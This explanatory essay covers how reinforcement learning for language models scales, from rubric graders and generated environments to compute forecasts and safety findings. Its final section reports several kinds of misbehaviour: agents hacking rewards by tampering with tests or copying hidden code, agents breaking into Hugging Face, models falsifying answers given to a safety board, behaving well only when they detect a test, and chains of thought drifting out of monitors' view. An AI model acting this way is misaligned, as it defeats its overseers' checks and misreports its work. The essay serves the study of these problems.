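No program can check whether a report is insightful or a refund was handled well. The main substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model applies to each answer. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for advising an urgent visit and 2 for mentioning a side effect. An answer that does only the first two earns 8 out of 10, a reward of 0.8, and training continues with GRPO as usual.

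Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak grader, scored the answers in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B scored them in others. Three leading models then regraded the answers as a check, but their grades were not used in training.

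Every 25 training steps, the team checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With the weak grader on medical questions, all three checking models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim the answer never made. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

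On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model kept improving until the end of training.

A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. The three checking models compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

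The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. HealthBench has a similar though smaller imbalance, so its scores may miss some of the damage. The evidence is also limited because the team trained each version only once and relied on models to check the answers, although those models agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

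Rubrics have worked better in other experiments. *Autorubric* (2026) describes RL on about 320 prompts with detailed instructions, using expert-written rubrics. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell. On a separate test, results for eight of nine types of instruction stayed level or improved, and answers didn't grow steadily longer. Instructions about format or content are easier to judge than medical advice, which may explain the better result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining exact rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

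Human comparisons avoid some of these errors, but they are slow. If a person took five minutes to judge each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, the work would take about 440,000 hours. RLHF therefore relies on a reward model, whose mistakes the policy can exploit. Expert judgement is also expensive. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, who include doctors and lawyers.

Tasks and rewards can also come from real use. DeepSeek collects failures reported by its staff, recreates the tools and conversation that led to each one, and trains the model on these reconstructions. Will Brown of Prime Intellect recommends something similar in his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Mistakes are often easier to recognise after their consequences appear, so he has several models review finished attempts and turns the errors they agree on into rubric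 questions. Training could also reward real outcomes, such as whether a customer came back, but these depend on many things besides what the agent did.

### Can models write their own environments?

In September 2025, Greenblatt thought AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own. He guessed it might take about three more years before they could do this, with AI helping people more and more in the meantime. A year later, models were already doing much of the work of building environments.

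For coding tasks, DeepSeek starts with a public repository or a recorded session with a coding agent. One agent checks that the project runs and designs a task with tests. Another sets up the sandbox and removes any traces of the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts for faults and shortcuts. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and the process repeats. DeepSeek also trains its models to write better tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness.

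DeepSeek calls this ability "far from perfect", but it left the algorithms unchanged and so credits better data and environments with essentially all the gains from post-training. The new model also had a new base model, so we can't tell how much the tasks contributed by comparing it with its predecessor.

Prime Intellect had more than 1,000 agents write tasks in parallel for several days with very little supervision. The agents produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 subject areas. The tasks were varied but often too easy. At the hardest level, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 79% of its attempts overall, and in at least 98% of its attempts on half of the tasks. In a short RL run, a weaker Qwen model improved from 30% to about 70% on its training tasks, but that result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other work.

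According to *AutoGym* (2026), generated tasks can be too easy because when a model writes a task in a single pass, the difficulty often comes from convoluted wording. One way to avoid this is to build up from a simple version, as Prime Intellect did.

Models are less reliable at writing graders. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write a grader for each of the 222 benchmark tasks that had passed their audit. They ran the graders on valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to cheat. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote graders that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Across all the models, the share of valid solutions accepted ranged from 21% to 70%.

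Most of these wrong rejections came from graders that rejected every solution. In one banking task, the grader's list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up, so it failed all nine valid solutions. In a separate batch from GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the graders rejected every solution, and those graders accounted for over 93% of the wrong rejections.

A grader that fails every attempt wastes RL compute, but it doesn't train the model to do anything wrong. A developer can catch such a grader by requiring a reference solution to pass, as Prime Intellect does.

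Graders that accept bad work are more dangerous than graders that reject good work, because training reinforces whatever they accept. GPT-6 Astra's graders passed 7.4% of attempts to cheat. If a third of the graders rejected everything, as in the separate batch, the others would have passed about 11%. A policy that makes millions of attempts has many chances to find a way of cheating that a grader accepts.

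A model's own tests don't reliably reveal its errors. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty graders in detail and found that the model had never seen a correct solution pass half of them, and had tested the rest only on solutions that shared its misreading of the task. A reference solution by the same model could easily repeat the misreading, which is one reason to let other agents attempt the task, as DeepSeek does.

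Repairing flawed environments can make them much more useful for training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of tasks on AI-generated websites were feasible at first, and up to three rounds of checking and repair raised this to 90.7%. Small models learned better from the repaired sites. On the unrepaired sites, many attempts failed because the site was broken, so the reward was a poor measure of what the model had done.

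Some environments can be generated from rules alone, without a language model. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) builds fictional worlds this way, so each extra task costs almost nothing and has an exactly known answer. The paper reports that these worlds can train capable search agents. This is evidence, at least for search, against Mechanize's expectation that companies would move away from such generated tasks. It is less clear whether rules could produce a convincing simulated office, with unclear requests and conflicting priorities.

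### When the result takes days

All of this assumes that the grader can score an attempt soon after it ends. In research and business, results may take days. Suppose that a training run needs 1,000 updates, each based on new attempts. The run lasts about three weeks if each update waits half an hour for results, but about five and a half years if it waits two days. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't shorten the wait for results.

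Overlapping the attempts with the updates shortens the wait, but the model then learns from outdated attempts, which slowed learning considerably in the OpenAI Five experiments. Attempts may also be expensive. If testing one research idea takes $100 of computing time, a group of 64 attempts costs $6,400, about 13 times Mechanize's $480.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) predicts the result of an experiment instead of running it. A copy of the agent's underlying language model reads the proposed solution and estimates the score it would get, and GRPO uses that estimate as the reward. This is much faster, but the agent learns to produce whatever the predictor rates highly, including ideas that would fail in a real test.

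Brown's approach is to work backwards from an existing result. A developer can remove a finished code change from a project, ask the model to recreate it, and grade the attempt with the existing tests. The same approach could work for a completed experiment, with the model asked to predict or reproduce the finding. The developer can then assign the reward immediately, but only for questions that someone has already answered.

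## How far can scaled RL carry AI progress?

In 2025, several forecasters tried to predict how long RL compute could keep growing at its early pace and what would happen to AI progress afterwards. Events in 2026 allow a first check of their predictions.

### The forecasts of 2025

Early forecasts were optimistic because RL was so cheap. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on RL for R1, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Epoch AI expected much better results soon, as companies raised their RL budgets by another few factors of ten. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions.

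Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, examined how long RL compute could keep growing faster than total training compute. RL compute seemed to be growing tenfold every three to five months, or between 250-fold and 10,000-fold a year, while total training compute at the leading companies was growing about fourfold a year. RL can outgrow the total only while it is a small part of it. He guessed that RL compute was less than a thousandfold below that of the largest training runs, so three more tenfold increases, taking 9 to 15 months, would close the gap. After that, RL compute would grow no faster than total training compute. He thought progress in reasoning models might then slow, but might not if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains.

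You's starting point was probably too high. He used an estimate that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generated 2 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek's published figures for R1-Zero suggest a total closer to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The lower figure would make the gap almost 40 times wider and add five to eight months to the time needed to close it at the growth rates he assumed.

His forecast about compute still looks right. If RL runs had started at the size of R1-Zero's and grown tenfold every five months, the slow end of his range, they would have reached about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP for all their training. This comparison starts with one company's model and ends with another's, and Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, but the early growth rate clearly didn't last for most models.

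Ord was more pessimistic about what would follow. He expected one or two more jumps from scaling RL while that still took little compute, after which longer thinking would be the only practical way left to turn compute into performance. He concluded that "we may be losing the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence." *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, also predicted a slowdown in 2026–27 as a best guess, but added that progress could speed up instead if models became useful enough to accelerate research inside AI companies.

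### Progress sped up

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other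 companies' are.

Progress was already fast during the comparison period, which covers the arrival of reasoning models, when RL compute was growing by factors of ten within months. If progress had depended mainly on growth in RL compute, it should have slowed as that growth slowed. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to RL while keeping total growth steady, and METR published no figures for separate stages of training.

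Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been especially useful here. Models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the tasks in the index.

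Kaplan's December article makes a related claim, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress here usually means anything that produces a better model from the same compute, which would include better RL tasks and graders as well as the invention of reasoning models. Kaplan is therefore giving methods more credit than compute, but this leaves open how much of the credit belongs to RL.

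### Was Ord wrong?

Ord's main claim is about how much a company gains from more RL compute if nothing else changes. Fast progress doesn't refute it, because other things did change. Suppose that a model gains ten index points whenever its effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows tenfold:

| | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Points gained | Points from compute alone |
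|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Year 2 | 4 times | 36 times | 144 times | 21.6 | 6.0 |

Progress doubles in the second year, but the return on compute is the same in both years. These figures are invented, but METR's finding could fit a situation like this. It could also fit one in which better tasks had made the RL curve steeper, in which case Ord's exchange rates would be out of date. Distinguishing between the two would require a leading company to publish scores for a recent model at several levels of RL compute, with the method held fixed.

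Ord's broader conclusion has held up less well. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving only RL and longer thinking to scale. But progress in pretraining sped up again in 2026, though how much of that improvement came from extra compute is not public.

### Better methods may need more compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that limited compute can matter even if algorithms drive most progress, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute to match a transformer at 10^15 FLOP, and about 28 times as much at 10^17 FLOP.

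The 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that pretraining became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. A developer who had stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout would have seen only a 155-fold gain, doubling about every 13 months. So a good deal of what looks like algorithmic progress depended on growing compute.

Forethought suspects that RL with verifiable rewards behaves the same way, because RL can only reinforce successes if a model sometimes succeeds, and small models level off much lower than large ones. The ScaleRL recipe did not help a 0.5-billion-parameter model much, which would fit this view. But nobody has measured how RL's advantage changes with scale, and Forethought acknowledges that its evidence is suggestive at best.

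Growing compute may inflate estimates of algorithmic progress less over one year than over eight. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the new methods at 10^25 instead, the old ones need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, so the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient. The first estimate is a third higher because compute grew. Davidson guesses that companies compare successive models in roughly this way, in which case their recent estimates of algorithmic progress would mostly hold if compute stopped growing. He can't check this, and asks companies to publish the data.

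### Routes to further gains

RL could keep contributing even if the return on each extra GPU-hour stays low.

Stronger base models are one way to get further with RL, since a better-pretrained model starts out more capable and usually improves faster under RL. Companies put off larger pretraining runs while spending on RL brought better returns. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns." He meant that companies would go back to pretraining once the easy gains from reasoning had run out. Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, as one would expect if he was right.

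John Schulman, then at OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024 that longer agent tasks would need more intelligent models and cost more to train on. He also thought that stronger models would need less training for each skill, because they more often do the right thing without it. If so, developers would not have to build environments for every kind of long task.

AI can also do some of the work of designing the training. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it attributes more of the speed-up in late 2025 to other causes. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 2 times, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated that AI sped up engineering 1.6-fold but overall progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold,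 because engineers are only part of the research staff and experiments also need compute.

The two estimates may differ because models improved in between, or because METR's was too high. METR calls its figure substantially uncertain. It also reports that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". RL seems well placed to benefit from AI's help, since models already write tasks and repair environments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

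### Thinking for longer than in training

James Tillman describes a further route, which he calls compute extrapolation. This is a model's ability to keep improving when it puts more effort into a task than it did during RL. For example, if a model's attempts during RL never exceed 100,000 tokens, it may stop improving beyond that length when people use it, or it may keep improving at a million tokens. Effort can also take other forms, such as the number of agents working together.

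A single very long attempt in training shouldn't count as the limit, because the model would learn little from it. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, therefore sets the limit, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. He then measures two things. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the model stops improving. The slope, p, compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict:

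score at compute C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is the curve fitted to scores below N. Say a model scores 60% at its limit of 100,000 tokens, and the trend predicts 70% at a million. If it scores 65%, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. If it stays at 60%, p is zero and there is no extrapolation. If it keeps improving up to 2 million tokens and then stops, its ceiling is 20, because 2 million is 20 times its limit.

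This would matter a lot for the cost of RL. At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens each cost $96. At 10 million tokens each, they cost $9,600. A developer whose model extrapolates well can train on the short attempts and leave the long ones to users. The cost then moves from training to use, as Ord predicted, but users pay it only for the tasks that justify it.

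Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 could not do this, and that companies began to master it only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some subjects. Published experiments support the first claim. The 2025 paper *e3* found that most reasoning models did not improve when run beyond the length they had trained on. It also showed that extrapolation is possible, by training a model to use its time to propose an answer, check it, refine it, and test other ideas before settling on one.

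Evidence that the leading models now extrapolate is harder to get, because companies don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training. MIRI found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period, but that this number was higher for newer models. Either better extrapolation or training on longer attempts would produce that pattern, and Tillman accepts that outsiders mostly can't tell the two apart.

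He expects the highest ceilings in subjects where a model can tell whether it is getting closer to an answer, such as mathematics and hacking. A model that can't recognise progress can't make good use of extra time. Compute extrapolation may come later or remain weak in work such as strategy or management, where partial progress is hard to judge.

### Learning from experience

Today's language models can take notes or reread a conversation, but their weights don't normally change while people use them. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems need to keep learning. They think human data is approaching its limits in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that imitating people can't produce knowledge people don't yet have. Future agents would learn from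 months or years of their own experience, with rewards that come from the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate rather than a grader's opinion of its advice.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated some 100 million more through RL. But AlphaProof used a program that could check every proof exactly and immediately. The health assistant would wait weeks for a noisy signal, and each user would provide only one stream of experience at a time. Learning during use therefore lacks the easy-to-run simulator and exact score that made RL work in games, but it provides real tasks and real results, which most environments only imitate.

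Sutton discusses the subject again in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, subtitled "Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again".

### What might stop progress?

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers to imagine that superintelligence has not transformed the world by 2036, and to name the most likely technical reason (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). The researchers were explaining a possible failure, not predicting one.

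Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised the possibility that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but still perform worse in the real world. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some of the generalisation needed to close that gap.

Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after about a month. Models catch up with people in some areas, but areas where they have worse judgement or can't check their own work still hold them back. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. He thought the cycle might repeat more often than people expect.

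Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, wondered how far transformers trained with RL are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Many people expect that once AI is even slightly better than every human researcher, companies will run so many copies that no other bottleneck can hold back rapid self-improvement. O'Neill thinks whether this happens depends on how much room for improvement the current recipe has.

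Some well-known sceptics point to the same weaknesses but expect them to last longer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected 2026 to begin a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He reasoned that models generalise much worse than people, so a model can excel on tests and still make elementary mistakes at work. A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that useful agents would take about a decade to get right. He compared RL to "sucking supervision through a straw", a complaint much like Ord's that a reward carries little information.

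Both statements were made before progress accelerated in 2026, and that acceleration makes a general stall look less likely. It is weaker evidence against Sutskever's main point, because METR measured well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader ability uncertain. Progress in a new age of research could also depend on new ideas and still be fast if AI does much of the research.

### Compute, money and task length

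Even if RL scales well, the supply of compute limits how fast a company can improve its models with it. Once RL takes a large, stable share of total compute that grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 20 months. A millionfold increase, which Ord thinks would be needed for one GPT-sized jump from RL alone, would take ten years.

Growth in total compute may slow as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how a slowdown would affect the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Both task length and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the task-length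 trend simply continued.

METR's finding fits poorly with that model, because progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. The model assumes that AI cannot accelerate its own development while compute stays fixed. However, METR's finding concerns a benchmark index rather than task length, and researchers also need compute for experiments, so a shortage could still slow them down.

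Money has been less of a constraint so far. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Such growth can pay for four times as much compute each year, but not for long. Three years of eightfold growth would multiply revenue by 512, turning $50 billion a year, for example, into about $26 trillion, more than a fifth of the world economy.

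Longer tasks also use up extra compute. If the number of tokens in an average attempt grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI had observed, while compute grows fourfold, a developer can run a fifth fewer attempts each year with a model of the same size. Using hardware more efficiently and getting more information from each attempt would both help. Compute extrapolation would help most, because a developer whose model learns from day-long tasks and keeps making progress on month-long ones would not have to train on the longer tasks at all.

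## Does more RL make models less safe?

RL reinforces whatever a grader accepts, so a flaw in the grader matters more the longer training goes on. Researchers want to know whether a model that learns to cheat in training also misbehaves in other situations, and whether people could tell.

### Why more training finds more flaws

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. About ten years ago, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to keep hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. Language models more often cheat by finding the answer online or tampering with the tests.

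A long training run is likely to turn up even rare exploits. If an exploit appeared once in 100,000 attempts, and every task allowed it, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have contained about 53 examples. GRPO strongly reinforces an exploit when it is the only success in its group. Suppose a task is impossible to complete honestly, the grader rewards only completion, and one rollout in a group of 16 cheats to get the reward. That rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, and the other 15 get −0.26 each. If none of them had cheated, the group would have had no effect on the model, so the model can learn only cheating from such a task.

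Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured the effect of flawed reward models in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its ratings and served as graders in RL. The graders' scores kept rising during training, but the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. It roughly followed the formula

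true score = d × (α − β log d)

The true score is the change in the large model's score since the start of RL. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain.

By this formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone by about 2.7 times that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 20, with a gain of 5.0 points. Larger graders had a smaller β. If β falls to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 55 and the gain there rises to 10.9 points. A better grader therefore allows much more useful training, but past some point more training still lowers the score.

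The formula describes learned reward models. Checking a mathematics answer against a reference leaves less to exploit, but tests for code and rubrics for essays have plenty of gaps. The rubric experiment described earlier showed the same rise and fall with its weak grader, but not with its strong one.

### Do models cheat more as RL grows?

The clearest evidence that cheating increased during RL comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then searched its earlier training runs for similar behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common during an RL run that contributed to the main model involved. Agents searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools.

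OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied its code and submitted it. The grader gave the agent a positive reward, so training reinforced the method.

Other models show little reward hacking. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, follows part of o3's RL training and finds that successful reward hacking stayed very low across all the training environments. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the model has little propensity for reward hacking.

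The research group EleutherAI had trouble producing reward hacking even on purpose. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with deliberately flawed graders, covering 26 types of exploit. Under RL, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

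The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The same amount of RL could therefore have very different effects on two models that are about equally able to hack.

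These findings are compatible. OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, so simple cheating may become rarer while the remaining cheating becomes more elaborate. In 2025, OpenAI researchers noticed that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as RL training increased. But none of these studies isolates the effect of compute. That would require several runs with the same model, tasks and graders but different amounts of RL, and a way to count the hacks that the graders miss.

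### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Models often know that they are cheating. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes systems that cheated even though their chains of thought showed they knew the user wouldn't want them to. The question is whether rewarding such cheating changes how a model behaves in general.

In the worst case, called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. Researchers first described this in early 2025, in models that had learned to write insecure code and then gave hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that the training makes a model act more like the kind of person who would behave that way, and in the text it learned from, people who do one bad thing on purpose tend to do others too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported emergent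 misalignment from reward hacking in production RL, which suggested that ordinary training could cause it without anyone choosing harmful examples.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for the same effect in o3. They ran some of Anthropic's tests on it and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, and no sign of a villainous character in its chains of thought. This is reassuring about o3, but it is hardly a failed replication, because successful hacking was very rare in that part of o3's training. If hacking causes the effect, o3 had little exposure to the cause.

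Other papers differ on how far cheating spreads. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking highly generalisable. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models trained in environments with exploitable flaws carried exploits over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". EleutherAI's results suggest that the base model could explain part of the disagreement, since GPT-OSS's hacking generalised much more readily than Qwen's.

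*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also compared exploits learned through RL with the same exploits passed on to a second model by fine-tuning. In several cases, those learned through RL were harder to remove. Scores on standard tests sometimes stayed the same or improved while the model was learning to exploit the flaws, so a developer watching only those scores would not have noticed the exploits.

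Common remedies may also hide the problem instead of solving it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that they can leave a model that behaves well in general but misbehaves when something in the context triggers it. If so, good behavior on a standard set of questions is weak evidence that the training worked.

### Can people still read the reasoning?

Overseers can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, usually with another model as a monitor. This is useful only if the text contains the relevant reasoning in a form the monitor can follow. The usual RL reward depends on the final answer, so nothing directly encourages the model to keep its reasoning clear.

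Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), measured how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In one test, the model gets an impossible coding task. If its program passes the tests, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of this in the chain of thought. The score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

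A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and correctly clears 95% of the honest attempts scores 0.86. Random guessing scores 0.25.

OpenAI researchers tested checkpoints from the company's own large RL runs, including those for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that RL did not materially reduce monitorability. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Because RL often lengthens them, RL may even improve monitorability, though a penalty on length could reverse this effect. Monitorability was generally quite low when the monitor saw only short chains of thought or only the model's actions.

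In one test, a monitor's ability to tell when a model was answering badly on purpose seemed to drop late in the model's training. A follow-up paper, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), traced the drop to noise. By that stage the model was rarely failing on purpose, so many of the cases the monitor appeared to miss were ordinary mistakes. With a stricter filter, too few valid cases remained after about step 600 to give a reliable score, so the test provides no evidence either way about the last part of the run.

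Earlier researchers had reported that monitorability improves early in RL with verifiable rewards, without extra effort. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested several model families and subjects and found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially their diversity. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scored several leading models on whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models did well on both, but the team warns that the scores measure their normal behaviour, not how they would reason if they were trying to avoid detection.

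The danger is greater when the reward depends on the reasoning itself. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* explains that if training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may stop writing about it and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade chains of thought during RL, but it later found that it had accidentally done so in runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses showed no clear drop in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* also offers some reassurance, because a model that can't control its chain of thought would find it hard to hide its reasoning on purpose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability itself a goal of training.

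A chain of thought can also become harder to read without any pressure to hide something. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed that o3 rarely used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" early in training, but increasingly used them for whatever might be checking or scoring its work. They had to read many transcripts to work out what these words meant, and a monitor that takes them literally could misunderstand the reasoning.

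### Does RL make models more aware of tests?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Muse Spark shortly before its release and found the highest rate of test awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often recognised a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. This makes Meta's finding of little reward hacking harder to interpret. Apollo's results do not show what caused the test awareness, because Apollo did not follow the model through training.

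Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran safety tests on checkpoints from part of o3's RL, before any safety training. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the course of these checkpoints, although the RL had not included such tests. The share stayed at zero on ordinary capability tests.

A broader category of reasoning, which the researchers call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might score or check the model's behaviour. Longer chains of thought don't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where their length hardly changed.

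The model did not clearly behave worse as a result. In one test, it filled in a survey about how much power it wanted, then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It increasingly reasoned about who might check, but how often it falsified the copy fluctuated without a significant overall change. More metagaming can lead to better or worse behaviour, depending on what the model thinks the checker wants.

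Reasoning about a grader is also different from obeying it. To measure obedience, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. The measure is

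grader gap = use of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − use when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

On checkpoints from an o3 RL run without safety training, the gap tended to grow during training. Comparisons between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. The team also checked the method on a version of GPT-OSS 120B that another group had trained to hack rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

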